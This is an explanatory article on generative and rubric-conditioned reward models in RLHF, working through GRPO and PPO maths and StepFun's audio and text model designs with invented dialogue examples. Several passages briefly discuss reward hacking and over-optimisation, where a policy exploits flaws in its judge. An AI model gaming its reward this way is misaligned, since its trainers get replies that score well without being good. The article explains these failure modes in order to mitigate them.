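# Rubric-conditioned and pairwise generative reward models in RLHF for dialogue

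## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its replies. Earlier training mostly teaches the model to imitate existing text by predicting it. In RLHF, the model writes whole replies, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind people prefer. RLHF suits goals that nobody can state as an exact rule, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origin to such problems.

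People cannot judge every reply produced during training, so developers use a reward model instead. In many recent systems, the reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. Developers can give it a list of written requirements for the reply, a second reply for comparison, or both. In each case, they must convert the verdict into a number that the training algorithm can use.

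### The training loop

The policy is the dialogue model being trained. In each round, it receives the conversation so far as its prompt and samples one or more replies. The reward model judges these replies, its verdicts are converted into numerical rewards, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward replies more probable and low-reward replies less probable. The next round uses new replies sampled from the adjusted policy.

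The classic large example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example replies and ranked replies sampled from models. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons.

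A raw reward gives no direction on its own. A score of 7 is a poor result on a prompt where the policy usually gets 9, and a fine one where it usually gets 4. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which measures how much better a sampled reply did than expected. The basic update follows the average, over all sampled tokens (the word-sized pieces in which a language model writes), of

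∇ log π(token | context) × advantage

where π is the probability that the policy gives the token and ∇ marks the change of parameters that raises it fastest. A positive advantage makes the token more probable next time and a negative one makes it less probable. The size of the advantage sets how hard the push is.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the incentive for large policy changes. PPO divides the token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Once that ratio rises above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for one with a negative advantage, moving it further does not improve the objective. These thresholds use the paper's suggested margin of 0.2. The paper tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks,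 with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. RLHF usually adds a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Ouyang and colleagues used one to limit over-optimisation, where the policy finds replies that score well under the reward model but would not please people.

PPO still needs an estimate of the expected reward. It gets one from a value function, a further network that learns alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dispensed with that network, which is typically about as large as the policy and has to make a prediction at every token although the reward model usually scores only the finished reply. The replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G replies to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the expectation. For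 reply i,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r is the reward and std the standard deviation. When the reward model scores only finished replies, every token of a reply receives the same advantage.

If four replies get rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the best reply gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 100 give the same advantages, as do 5, 5, 5 and 6, because the formula ignores the reward's unit and zero point and keeps only the relative spacing. It therefore magnifies small differences, and rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 100.

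If all the replies in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, but the policy still learns nothing from those rewards. According to *RePO* (2025), this problem is most apparent on very easy or very hard tasks, and when the policy's replies resemble one another. The same thing happens when the replies differ but the judge cannot tell them apart.

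### Scores learned from comparisons

The InstructGPT reward model was a scalar reward model: it took a prompt and a reply and put out one number, with no written judgment. Lambert describes the usual design as a language model with a linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into the score. The contractors never supplied such scores for it to copy. They only ranked replies, and the Bradley-Terry model connects choices of that sort with scores. If replies a and b have scores s_a and s_b, then

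P(a beats b) = σ(s_a − s_b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to minimise, over all the collected pairs,

loss = −log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

The loss is 0.13 when the network scores the winner 2 points above the loser and 2.13 when it scores the winner 2 points below, so the pairs it ranks incorrectly change the network most.

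Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine replies to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. In a cross-validation test, their reward models predicted the choices of contractors who had contributed training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, about 73%.

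Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues had to fix one by shifting the scale until the contractors' example replies averaged 0. The formula also works backwards. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, invert it for a policy reply y and a reference response, meaning a reply against which the judge compares the policy's own:

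s_y − s_ref = log [ P(y beats ref) / (1 − P(y beats ref)) ]

Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a reply's score relative to a reference reply is the log-odds of it beating that reply. A judge that only estimates how likely one reply is to beat another can therefore still supply a scalar reward.

### Judges that write

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgment of a reply, which developers convert into a reward. Mahan and colleagues gave theirs two replies and asked for the letter of the better one. The probability the model assigns to a reply's letter can serve as an estimate of the probability that the reply is better, and so can the share of repeated samples that choose it. In a second version, the model reasoned in writing before giving the letter.

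Without special training as a judge, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the preference labels in a general instruction-following dataset 52% of the time when it answered immediately, barely above chance, and 68% of the time with written reasoning and a majority vote. Training the reasoning judge on preference data raised agreement to 74%, matching a Bradley-Terry model built on the same Llama model. The trained judge also did better than the Bradley-Terry model on prompts unlike the training data.

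In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One reply is "Dolphin and shark." The other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The trained judge picked the short reply because the user had asked for two. The untrained judge called the longer list more comprehensive and possibly more helpful. Both arguments have some merit, and a score alone would not have shown how they differed.

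Scalar models are still useful, though. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that they clearly beat every generative model it tested on tasks with verifiable answers, but did poorly on various other benchmarks.

A scalar model's output can go straight into the advantage formula, but a written verdict must first be turned into a number by a rule called the reward mapping, φ. Suppose a judge places four replies at four different levels, from much worse than the reference to much better. If φ assigns them 0, 1, 2 and 3, GRPO produces advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If φ records only losses and wins, the same verdicts become 0, 0, 1 and 1. The advantages are then −1, −1, 1 and 1, so training rewards a clear win no more than a narrow one.

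### Scoring, comparing, and the place of a rubric

In absolute scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge receives only one reply and rates it. In pairwise judgment, the judge receives two replies to the same prompt and decides which is better, and it may also be allowed to indicate how much better or to declare a tie.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a reply to a given prompt, often with weights. When the rubric is in the judge's input, the judgment is rubric-conditioned. It is easy to take this for a variety of absolute scoring, since the standard formula adds up points. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it as

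reward = w_1·s_1 + w_2·s_2 + … + w_K·s_K

where s_k is the reply's score on criterion k and w_k is the weight of that criterion. But they also allow for systems that turn criterion scores into preferences between replies, and Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, define pointwise and pairwise evaluation alike as judgment by specified criteria. A rubric settles the standard of judgment and leaves open how many replies the judge receives, so there are four combinations.

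| | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | The judge rates one reply on overall quality | The judge rates one reply by the listed criteria |
| Pairwise judgment | The judge picks the better of two replies overall | The judge picks the better of two replies by the listed criteria |

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates atomic rubric criteria, which check whether a reply does a certain thing, from analytic ones, which grade a dimension of quality such as clarity. Some rubrics restate the constraints in the user's instructions. Others are written to distinguish particular candidate replies, so they suit comparison.

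GRPO turns scores into comparisons within a group by subtracting the group mean, even when the judge scores each reply alone. If the judge scores every reply to a prompt two points too low, the subtraction removes the error, but inconsistent strictness between replies still distorts the training signal. In pairwise judgment, the judge sees both replies together and can apply a single standard to them. The two methods can disagree. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give one reply 5 and another 4 yet fail to prefer the first in a direct comparison, and other researchers have since measured this discrepancy.

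### Why dialogue needs both kinds of check

Some of what a user wants from a conversation can be listed as criteria, such as a length limit, a persona, or an instruction that the user gave three turns ago and expects the model to remember. Tone is harder to list. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests a quick practice run and then rest. Most people would much prefer the second reply, although the advice is nearly the same. A criterion such as "expresses sympathy" would catch part of the difference, but a stock phrase can satisfy it.

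Ouyang and colleagues already had labellers rate the overall quality of a reply from 1 to 7 and separately mark whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. In the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the StepFun-Audio Team makes the same distinction for spoken dialogue, between explicit constraints and qualities that are "only weakly specifiable", such as naturalness and tone, and uses one reward model for both. For a later StepFun model, the *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) relies mainly on preference comparisons and adds rubric scores where consistency across turns matters most.

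An invented conversation shows how the two checks can give different results. Sam first asks the model to keep its replies to at most two sentences and to call him by name. Three turns later, he writes that he has failed his driving test. The policy samples replies A to D, and R is the reference response.

| Reply | Text | At most two sentences | Uses the name | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I'm so sorry, Sam, that's a horrible feeling after all that practice. You can rebook whenever you're ready, and the examiner's notes will show you what to work on. | Yes | Yes | Warm |
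| B | Sam, you can rebook the test. Check the examiner's notes first. | Yes | Yes | Cold |
| C | Oh Sam, I'm so sorry. You put your heart into this, and it hurts to fall short on the day. One bad morning doesn't make you a bad driver. Be kind to yourself tonight. I'm here if you want to go over it, or if you'd rather talk about anything else. | No (five) | Yes | Warmest |
| D | Many candidates fail. A waiting period applies before the next attempt. The examiner's notes list the faults. Further lessons should address those faults. A new booking requires a new fee. | No (five) | No | Cold |
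| R | Sorry to hear that, Sam. You can rebook and use the examiner's notes to prepare. | Yes | Yes | Mildly warm |

The rubric for this prompt has two criteria, length with weight 2 and the name with weight 1. It doesn't cover warmth, the main difference between A and B. C is the warmest reply, but it fails the length criterion.

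## Step-Audio-R1.5: one reward model for requirements and preference

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, published its design for Step-Audio-R1.5 in April 2026. The model takes speech as input, reasons in writing and then replies. During training, a generative reward model compares each reply with a reference response, using a rubric as well if the prompt comes with one. The same reward model can therefore check the length limit and judge the tone in Sam's conversation.

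The design grew out of a problem with StepFun's earlier model, Step-Audio-R1, whose reinforcement learning used questions with known answers. According to the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), the reward for a question about an audio clip was

reward = 0.8 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (1 if the model wrote out its reasoning, otherwise 0)

In a run without the second term, the model's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 within 60 training iterations. The policy tends to drop behavior that the reward doesn't measure. Sam's message about his driving test has no correct answer, so a reward that checks for one cannot distinguish a warm reply from a cold one.

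In the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report*, the StepFun-Audio Team writes that long training on checkable answers made models more accurate on tests but made their replies terse, mechanical and emotionally flat. The team calls this the "verifiable reward trap" and describes it as consistent and reproducible, but gives no figures for it.

### The optional rubric

The new reward model produces a verdict g:

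g = R(H, y, y_ref; c)

H is the dialogue history, y is the policy's reply, y_ref is the reference response and c is the rubric. For a prompt without explicit criteria, c is empty. The verdict places the reply on one of several ordinal levels, which have an order but no fixed distance between them. The reward mapping then turns the level into a number:

r = φ(g)

The judge receives the conversation and two replies, plus the rubric when c is present. When c is empty, the judge decides which reply is better overall. The formula includes the reference response in both cases.

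The paper's text is less clear than its formula. It first describes the rubric mode as assessing "whether the response satisfies the intended requirements", and mentions a reference only for the mode without a rubric. A few paragraphs later, it says the whole reward model compares the policy's reply with a reference instead of giving it an absolute score. This matches the formula, so the reward model probably compares replies in both modes and uses the rubric, when there is one, to decide what to compare. Checking requirements alone would train the policy differently, as Sam's example will show.

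The rewards feed a PPO-style objective, which training tries to maximise:

L = E[ min(ρ_t·Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â_t) ] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first part is PPO's limited update, where Â_t is the advantage at token t, ρ_t is the probability ratio and ε is the margin. The second part is the usual penalty on drift, where β weights the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy π_θ has moved from a reference policy π_ref. The reference policy is typically the model from which reinforcement learning started, and is unrelated to the reference response y_ref, which is text.

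Step-Audio-R1 was trained with this penalty set to zero so that the policy could explore freely. StepFun explains the penalty's return only as regularisation, but over-optimisation is a greater risk when the reward comes from a judge's verdicts than when a program can check the answers.

StepFun's objective conditions the policy's probabilities on both the dialogue history and c, which would mean that the policy receives the rubric before it replies. Users don't normally supply a rubric, so a policy trained this way might learn to follow criteria it is given without learning to find them in the conversation. The conditioning on c may only be loose notation, since the team does not comment on it.

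### Sam's four replies with and without the rubric

StepFun does not publish φ or the number of levels, so both are invented for this example. The judge rates a reply −2 (much worse than the reference), −1 (worse), 0 (equal), +1 (better) or +2 (much better). We set φ(g) = g/2, so rewards run from −1 to +1. The advantages in the table come from the GRPO formula, but StepFun does not say how it estimates advantages.

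| Reply | g, no rubric | Reward | Advantage | g, with rubric | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, warm) | +1 | +0.5 | +0.58 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.61 |
| B (short, cold) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.96 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.23 |
| C (long, warmest) | +2 | +1.0 | +1.35 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.23 |
| D (long, cold, no name) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.96 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.15 |

Without the rubric, C scores highest of the four because the judge rates it much warmer than the reference and ignores its five-sentence length. With the rubric, the judge penalizes C for breaking the length limit, which the reference meets, so C's reward falls from +1 to −0.5. Its advantage also changes from positive to negative, so training now makes the reply less probable. B's advantage rises from −0.96 to −0.23, although its verdict is the same in both columns, because C's lower reward reduces the group average.

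The rubric adds no new information here, because Sam stated his length limit in the conversation and the judge has the conversation in both modes. A careful judge might have penalised C without a rubric. The example assumes that the judge overlooks a request from three turns earlier, and a rubric makes that mistake less likely.

Now suppose that the rubric mode only checks requirements. With weights of 2 for length and 1 for the name, A and B both score 3, C scores 1 and D scores 0. The advantages become +0.96 for A and B, −0.58 for C and −1.35 for D. Training would encourage the cold reply B as much as the warm reply A, whereas the comparison in the table discourages B. The reference also scores 3, so no reply could beat it. This scoring is close to Rubrics as Rewards, a method covered later in which the judge scores each response alone.

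The choice of φ also has effects that the table does not show. The scale of φ makes no difference under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. In an algorithm without that division, doubling every reward would double the first part of the objective but leave the KL penalty unchanged, so the penalty would do less to limit the policy's drift. Uneven steps in φ matter under either method. If φ gave +2 a far larger reward than +1, training would favour occasional brilliant replies over reliably good ones. Step 3.5 Flash, another StepFun model and the subject of the next section, uses a win rate to convert scores to rewards.

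### Comparison, levels and joint training

The team argues that many aspects of a spoken conversation are hard to calibrate on a single absolute scale. A judge scoring warmth out of ten has to decide what a 7 means and apply that standard consistently across replies. If the judge can also see R, it only has to decide whether the reply is warmer than R.

That is a reasonable argument, but the reference solves only part of the problem. The judge compares A with R and C with R separately, so training relies on "better" and "much better" meaning the same thing in both judgments. The more levels the scale has, the more consistent the judge must be about the boundaries between them. Experiments covered later test the claim more directly by having the same judge give both scores and comparisons.

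StepFun wants several levels so that the reward can separate a clear win from a narrow one, as it does for C and A without the rubric. Step-Audio-R1 had only right-or-wrong rewards, so StepFun sampled eight answers to each candidate question and kept only questions that the model got right three to six times, to avoid ones that were too easy or perhaps impossible.

The choice of reference response needs similar care. If R is much weaker than every sampled reply, all the replies get the top level and their advantages vanish. The same may happen at the bottom level if R is far better than anything the policy can produce. The best reference is therefore one that the policy sometimes beats, and it may need replacing as the policy improves. StepFun does not say whether people, a stronger model or an earlier version of the policy wrote its references, or whether it replaced them during training.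 It also does not say who wrote the rubrics or how it chose which prompts would have one.

The team trained on both kinds of prompt together. When it trained on them in sequence, it observed "non-trivial forgetting", in which optimising the second kind of behaviour damaged what the policy had learned about the first. It gives no scores for the sequential runs and does not say which order did more harm.

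Sam's replies suggest how this could happen. Suppose the first stage uses rubrics to teach the policy to follow length limits, and the second uses preference alone, with a judge that keeps rewarding replies like C. Nothing in the second stage penalises the extra sentences, so the policy gradually stops following the limits. A KL penalty would slow this, but it discourages all drift alike and doesn't specifically protect the length limits.

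In joint training, the reward model keeps penalising C on rubric prompts while rewarding warmth on preference prompts. These two signals can coexist because the policy is conditioned on the conversation, so it can learn to write at length unless the user has asked for brevity. Users probably want that behaviour. How well joint training works should depend on the proportion of each prompt type, which StepFun does not publish.

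### The results against Step-Audio-R1

StepFun tested the new model and its predecessor on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Main task | Step-Audio-R1 | Step-Audio-R1.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio MultiChallenge | Multi-turn conversation | 24.61 | 41.15 | +16.54 |
| Big Bench Audio | Spoken logic problems | 98.29 | 98.30 | +0.01 |
| MMSU | Understanding speech | 75.68 | 79.03 | +3.35 |
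| MMAU | Understanding audio in general | 77.00 | 77.90 | +0.90 |
| Spoken MQA | Spoken maths problems | 95.06 | 93.74 | −1.32 |
| Step-Caption | Describing a voice | 70.60 | 71.48 | +0.88 |
| Step-DU | Answering speakers' questions about their own voices | 64.37 | 82.76 | +18.39 |
| Step-SPQA | Answering questions about vocal and acoustic features | 74.36 | 79.40 | +5.04 |
| Average | | 72.50 | 77.97 | +5.47 |

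Two benchmarks account for about four-fifths of the rise in the average. One of them, Step-DU, has only 87 recordings, so its gain of 18.39 points comes from 16 more correct answers. The score on Spoken MQA fell slightly and the score on logic problems did not change, which supports StepFun's claim that the new training preserved most of the model's reasoning ability.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant test for dialogue. It contains 452 conversations of three to eight turns, collected from 47 speakers. They test whether a model remembers details from earlier turns, keeps following instructions, stays consistent with its own statements and copes when speakers correct themselves. Contributors talked to one of two existing models until it failed, then wrote yes-or-no criteria for the reply it should have given. The 1,712 criteria average just under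 four per conversation.

Every model tested receives the same history, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's earlier turns as text, and generates only the final reply. A judge, OpenAI's o4-mini in the original set-up, then checks the reply's text against each criterion. The reply passes only if it meets all of them, and the main score is the percentage of conversations passed.

In one conversation, a user asks the model to play a wedding photographer and to answer every question with one counterargument and one follow-up question. In the last turn, the user asks two questions at once, so the rubric has four criteria. Qwen 3 Omni's reply met three of them and still failed. Because of this strictness, Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the original tests, passed only 54.65% of conversations, although it met 82.54% of the criteria in an average conversation.

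The judge, o4-mini, seems dependable for this kind of checking. Gosai and colleagues compared its decisions with human graders' across all 1,712 criteria and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Comparing scores between papers is riskier. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.37 in StepFun's tests, nearly 12 points above the original figure. StepFun ran all its baselines in its own evaluation framework and does not name the judge it used for this benchmark. *From Awareness to Adherence* (2026) used gpt-5-nano in place of o4-mini. The rise from 24.61 to 41.15 is more trustworthy because both scores come from StepFun's own tests.

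The rise is substantial, equivalent to passing about 75 more conversations, but it mostly concerns explicit requirements. If Sam's conversation were in the benchmark with its two criteria, A and B would pass, despite B's coldness, and C and D would fail. Contributors were told to leave general conversational qualities out of their criteria, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the naturalness and tone that StepFun set out to improve.

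It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the reward model. Before reinforcement learning, StepFun trained the new model further on audio and then fine-tuned it on multi-turn conversations. The fine-tuning targeted continuity between turns, instruction following, and robust responses to interruptions and revisions, which are much the same skills that Audio MultiChallenge tests. StepFun reports no score for the model between fine-tuning and RLHF, so the reward model could account for most of the 16.54 points or only a few.

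To isolate the effect of the design, StepFun would need to train the same starting model with the same judge and prompts, once with comparisons and once with absolute scores. It reports no such experiment, and none that removes the rubrics or reduces the levels to two. In the report's introduction, StepFun says it trained the reward model on human preference judgments of whole interactions, but it does not say how many judgments it collected or how often the model agrees with people.

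Reply length is another possible factor. Gosai and colleagues found that models with longer replies tended to meet more criteria, in a roughly linear relationship. They read the Gemini models' replies and found no sign that verbosity was the main cause of those models' high scores. StepFun does not publish reply lengths for its two models, so readers cannot make the same check.

Finally, Step-Audio-R1.5 outputs text. Some of the eight benchmarks test whether it can hear age, emotion or speaking rate in a user's voice, but none tests how a reply sounds, so these scores don't support StepFun's claims about prosody (the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech). Speaking may also make the task harder. When Gosai and colleagues tested models that could reply in either form, the average pass rate was 19.36% for text and 16.76% for audio. Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard now ranks text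 and audio output separately.

### StepAudio 2.5

StepFun's next system, StepAudio 2.5 (May 2026), does produce speech. It has separate branches for speech recognition, speech synthesis and live conversation. The conversation branch, called Realtime, again uses a generative reward model, reference responses and a PPO-style objective with a KL penalty. Its training prompts include multi-turn dialogues, which encourage consistency across exchanges, and single-turn prompts, which leave more room for long reasoning.

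The rubric has a slightly different place in this system. In Step-Audio-R1.5, it is an optional input to a single verdict. In the *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report*, rubric scores complement a primary preference signal. If the two produce separate numbers for the same reply, StepFun needs a rule for combining them, and it does not publish one. The simplest would be

reward = preference reward + λ × rubric score

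With the preference rewards from the table above, A starts at 0.5 and C at 1. A meets the whole rubric and scores 1, while C earns only the point for using Sam's name and scores 1/3. A overtakes C when λ is above 0.75. Below that value, training still favors a reply that is warm enough, even if it ignores Sam's request. Step-Audio-R1.5 calls preference the primary signal, which suggests that λ is fairly low. That would be risky for firm instructions like Sam's.

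The speech-synthesis branch applies pairwise judgment to sound. For a prompt x, the policy generates speech y, and the training data supplies a high-quality reference y*. The reward is

r = s(r_φ(x, y, y*))

The reward model r_φ gives a numerical preference score for y relative to y*, and s reshapes that score before training uses it. Unlike in the earlier formula, φ here stands for the reward model's parameters, and s is the reward mapping. StepFun does not specify how s reshapes the score, but such a function could, for instance, cap very high scores so that a few of them do not dominate an update.

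StepFun used human listeners for the final evaluation of this branch. They compared pairs of clips, presented in no fixed order, and gave reasons for their choices. StepFun preferred this method to absolute ratings because raters apply such scales inconsistently, which is the calibration argument applied to people. Across 774 prompts, StepAudio 2.5 won 67.6% of comparisons against three commercial systems.

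StepFun also avoided language-model judges for this test, saying that they still struggle to assess prosody and complex emotion. Yet it used a generative reward model to reward those same qualities in training. The listening test suggests that the finished system sounds good, but it doesn't show that the reward model's scores match listeners' judgments, and StepFun gives no figures for agreement between them.

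Human raters scored conversations held with Realtime through a mobile app. The model card, StepFun's *StepAudio 2.5 Realtime* (2026), reports a score of 80.41, and the technical report gives a 10.0-point lead over the next-best system. This is better evidence about conversational quality than any of the Step-Audio-R1.5 benchmarks, because people talked with the system and heard its replies. But StepFun ran the evaluation itself and does not report the number of raters or conversations. The systems compared also differed in training data, voices and base models. StepFun fine-tuned Realtime on about a million synthetic personas and credits the result to its work on persona and naturalness as a whole. The evaluation included no version of Realtime trained with a different reward, so it does not isolate the reward's effect.

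## Step 3.5 Flash: a win rate against a fixed reference

StepFun did not publish the reward mapping for Step-Audio-R1.5, but two months earlier it had described one for Step 3.5 Flash, a text model from February 2026 meant mainly for coding and other work tasks. Where a program or a second model can check an answer, that check supplies the reward. For other tasks, a generative reward model compares the policy's reply with a fixed reference, and the reward is the estimated probability that the reply wins (StepFun Team, *Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026). The audio model may well use a different mapping, since its judge sorts replies into ordinal levels instead of giving a confidence.

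### From confidence to reward

The judge reasons in writing and then outputs a confidence score for the reply's chance of beating the reference. StepFun converts the score into a Bradley-Terry win rate:

p = σ(Δ)

Here Δ is the reply's Bradley-Terry score minus the reference's. StepFun does not give the range of the confidence score. If it were already a probability, it would need little conversion, so it is probably a number like Δ, negative for a likely loss and positive for a likely win. The calculations below assume this.

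To make the judge, StepFun fine-tuned its own model on judging prompts and then applied reinforcement learning with preference pairs and a log-sigmoid loss, similar to the loss for a scalar reward model. A pairwise judge gives one confidence for the pair, which can stand in for the difference between two scores. StepFun does not print the formula, but the direct translation would be

judge's reward = log σ(Δ) if people preferred the first reply, log σ(−Δ) if they preferred the second

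This loss favors confidence that matches actual win rates. Suppose people prefer the first reply in 70% of pairs of a certain kind. A judge that reports 70% for each of these pairs scores −0.61 on average, while one that reports 99% scores −1.39. If training instead gave 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, both judges would score the same, and nothing would keep their confidence accurate. A policy reward built from that confidence would then mean very little. StepFun publishes no test of how well its judge's confidence matches actual win rates.

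StepFun subtracts a length penalty from the confidence score before converting it to a win rate. In an invented example, Sam's four replies have win probabilities of 0.70 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.80 for C and 0.20 for D. C's confidence score against the reference is then 1.39, and A's is 0.85. If the penalty subtracts 1 from the scores of the five-sentence replies, C and D, C's win rate falls to 0.60, below A's, and D's falls to 0.08. The penalty is meant to stop replies from getting longer during training and is unrelated to Sam's request for two sentences. StepFun does not say how large the penalty is or where it starts.

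Subtracting the length penalty from the confidence Δ, rather than from the win rate, keeps the trade-off between length and quality constant. Subtracting 0.05 from the win rate is equivalent to lowering Δ by 0.20 when the reply is level with the reference, but by 0.75 when the win rate is 0.95. A policy penalized this way would therefore give up more and more quality for brevity as it improved.

Replies with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or language inconsistencies receive zero reward, whatever the judge's verdict. If C had promised Sam that he would certainly pass next time, its reward would fall from 0.80 to 0, even if the judge liked the reassurance. The penalty is smaller on hard prompts, where a reply with a 5% chance of winning would lose only 0.05 for inventing a source. The rule also hasn't removed every fault it targets, since *Step 3.5 Flash* still lists mixed-language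 output among the problems that can appear in long, multi-turn dialogues.

### MetaRM and right answers for wrong reasons

A judge can choose the better reply for a bad reason. It might prefer A to the reference because A "mentions the examiner's notes and the reference doesn't", when the reference mentions them too. Or it might prefer A because A is longer. The log-sigmoid loss rewards both judgments in full, and a judge that learns to favour length will later favour C because it is long.

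StepFun's remedy is MetaRM, a verifier that checks the judge's reasoning during the judge's training. When MetaRM detects a correct preference based on flawed logic, it reduces the training reward. MetaRM is also a model, so it can be wrong too, and StepFun doesn't report its accuracy.

In tests over 200 reinforcement learning steps on an internal model, StepFun found that the judge with MetaRM outperformed the ordinary one by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. StepFun doesn't name the benchmarks or specify whether the benchmarks measured the judges themselves or policies trained on their judgments.

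If the benchmarks measured judging accuracy, the gain might not carry over to the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the most accurate judge on a fixed test was not the best source of rewards. If the benchmarks measured policies, the result depends on when StepFun stopped training. In another experiment in the same paper, a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of that judge stood at 542. Which judge looks better therefore depends on whether the comparison is made at the peak or at step 460.

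StepFun's published results give little evidence about the preference reward as a whole. The gains it plots over the course of reinforcement learning come from training on checkable answers. The finished model scored 55.7 on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, against 73.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 71.9 for GPT-5.2, but StepFun doesn't compare it with a version trained without the win-rate reward.

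### When the policy overtakes the reference

A fixed reference does not improve, but the policy does, and the win rate flattens as it approaches 1. Its slope is

dp/dΔ = e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ))² = p(1 − p)

The same improvement in quality therefore earns less and less.

| Win rate p | Slope p(1 − p) | Extra reward when Δ rises by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.009 |
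| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.002 |

The curve is equally flat at the other end, so a policy that loses 95% of the time also gets little reward for a small improvement.

This matters for Step 3.5 Flash because StepFun estimates advantages with a trained value function, as in PPO. It does not use GRPO, although it samples eight replies to each preference prompt. A reply that is 0.2 better than expected gets an advantage of about 0.05 on an evenly matched prompt, but about 0.009 on one where the policy already wins 95% of the time. Evenly matched prompts therefore have more influence on training.

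Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* that this flattening keeps the policy from over-optimising prompts on which it is already far ahead, and so reduces reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its judge. Their ByteDance system also uses the probability of beating a stored answer as the reward. It shows the judge the pair in both orders and averages the results, so a reply identical to the stored answer gets exactly 0.5.

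This argument has some merit. When a reply is already much better than the reference, a further rise in the score may owe more to the judge's weaknesses than to quality. But a weak reference also produces a high win rate, and the reward then flattens while the replies still have obvious room to improve.

Xu and colleagues also point out a difficulty with the value function. The reward depends on the stored answer, which the policy isn't given. If the value function is given that answer, its estimates fit the reward but rely on information the policy lacks. Otherwise, it has to predict how a reply will compare with an unknown answer. GRPO avoids this problem because every reply in a group is compared with the same reference, and the group's average reward replaces the value function's prediction.

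### What normalisation restores

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which largely cancels the flattening. The slope p(1 − p) shrinks the differences between win rates and their standard deviation by nearly the same factor. Suppose four replies have leads over the reference that differ from the group's average by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. If the average lead is zero, the win rates run from 0.43 to 0.57 and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the average lead corresponds to a win rate of 0.95, the win rates run only from 0.93 to 0.96, but the advantages are similar, at −1.42, −0.36, 0.52 and 1.26.

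The division enlarges errors as much as real differences in quality. If repeated judgments of the same reply vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 in the win rate, real differences account for 89% of the variance in rewards for the evenly matched group, but only 22% for the group near 0.95. GRPO still scales the second group's rewards up to full-sized advantages, so its effect on the policy comes mostly from noise in the judgments.

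How serious this is depends on where the error enters. The flattening shrinks an error in Δ along with the real differences, so the ratio between them hardly changes, but it does not shrink an error in the reported win rate, such as rounding to the nearest 5%. If all the replies are equally good, any error becomes a full-sized advantage, whatever the win rate. In *AudioRSI*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, and saw no instability as a result.

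### Moving the reference

Replacing the reference with a stronger one counteracts the flattening. If the policy beats its reference 95% of the time, a new reference as good as the policy's typical reply brings the win rate back to 50%, where it responds most to changes in reply quality.

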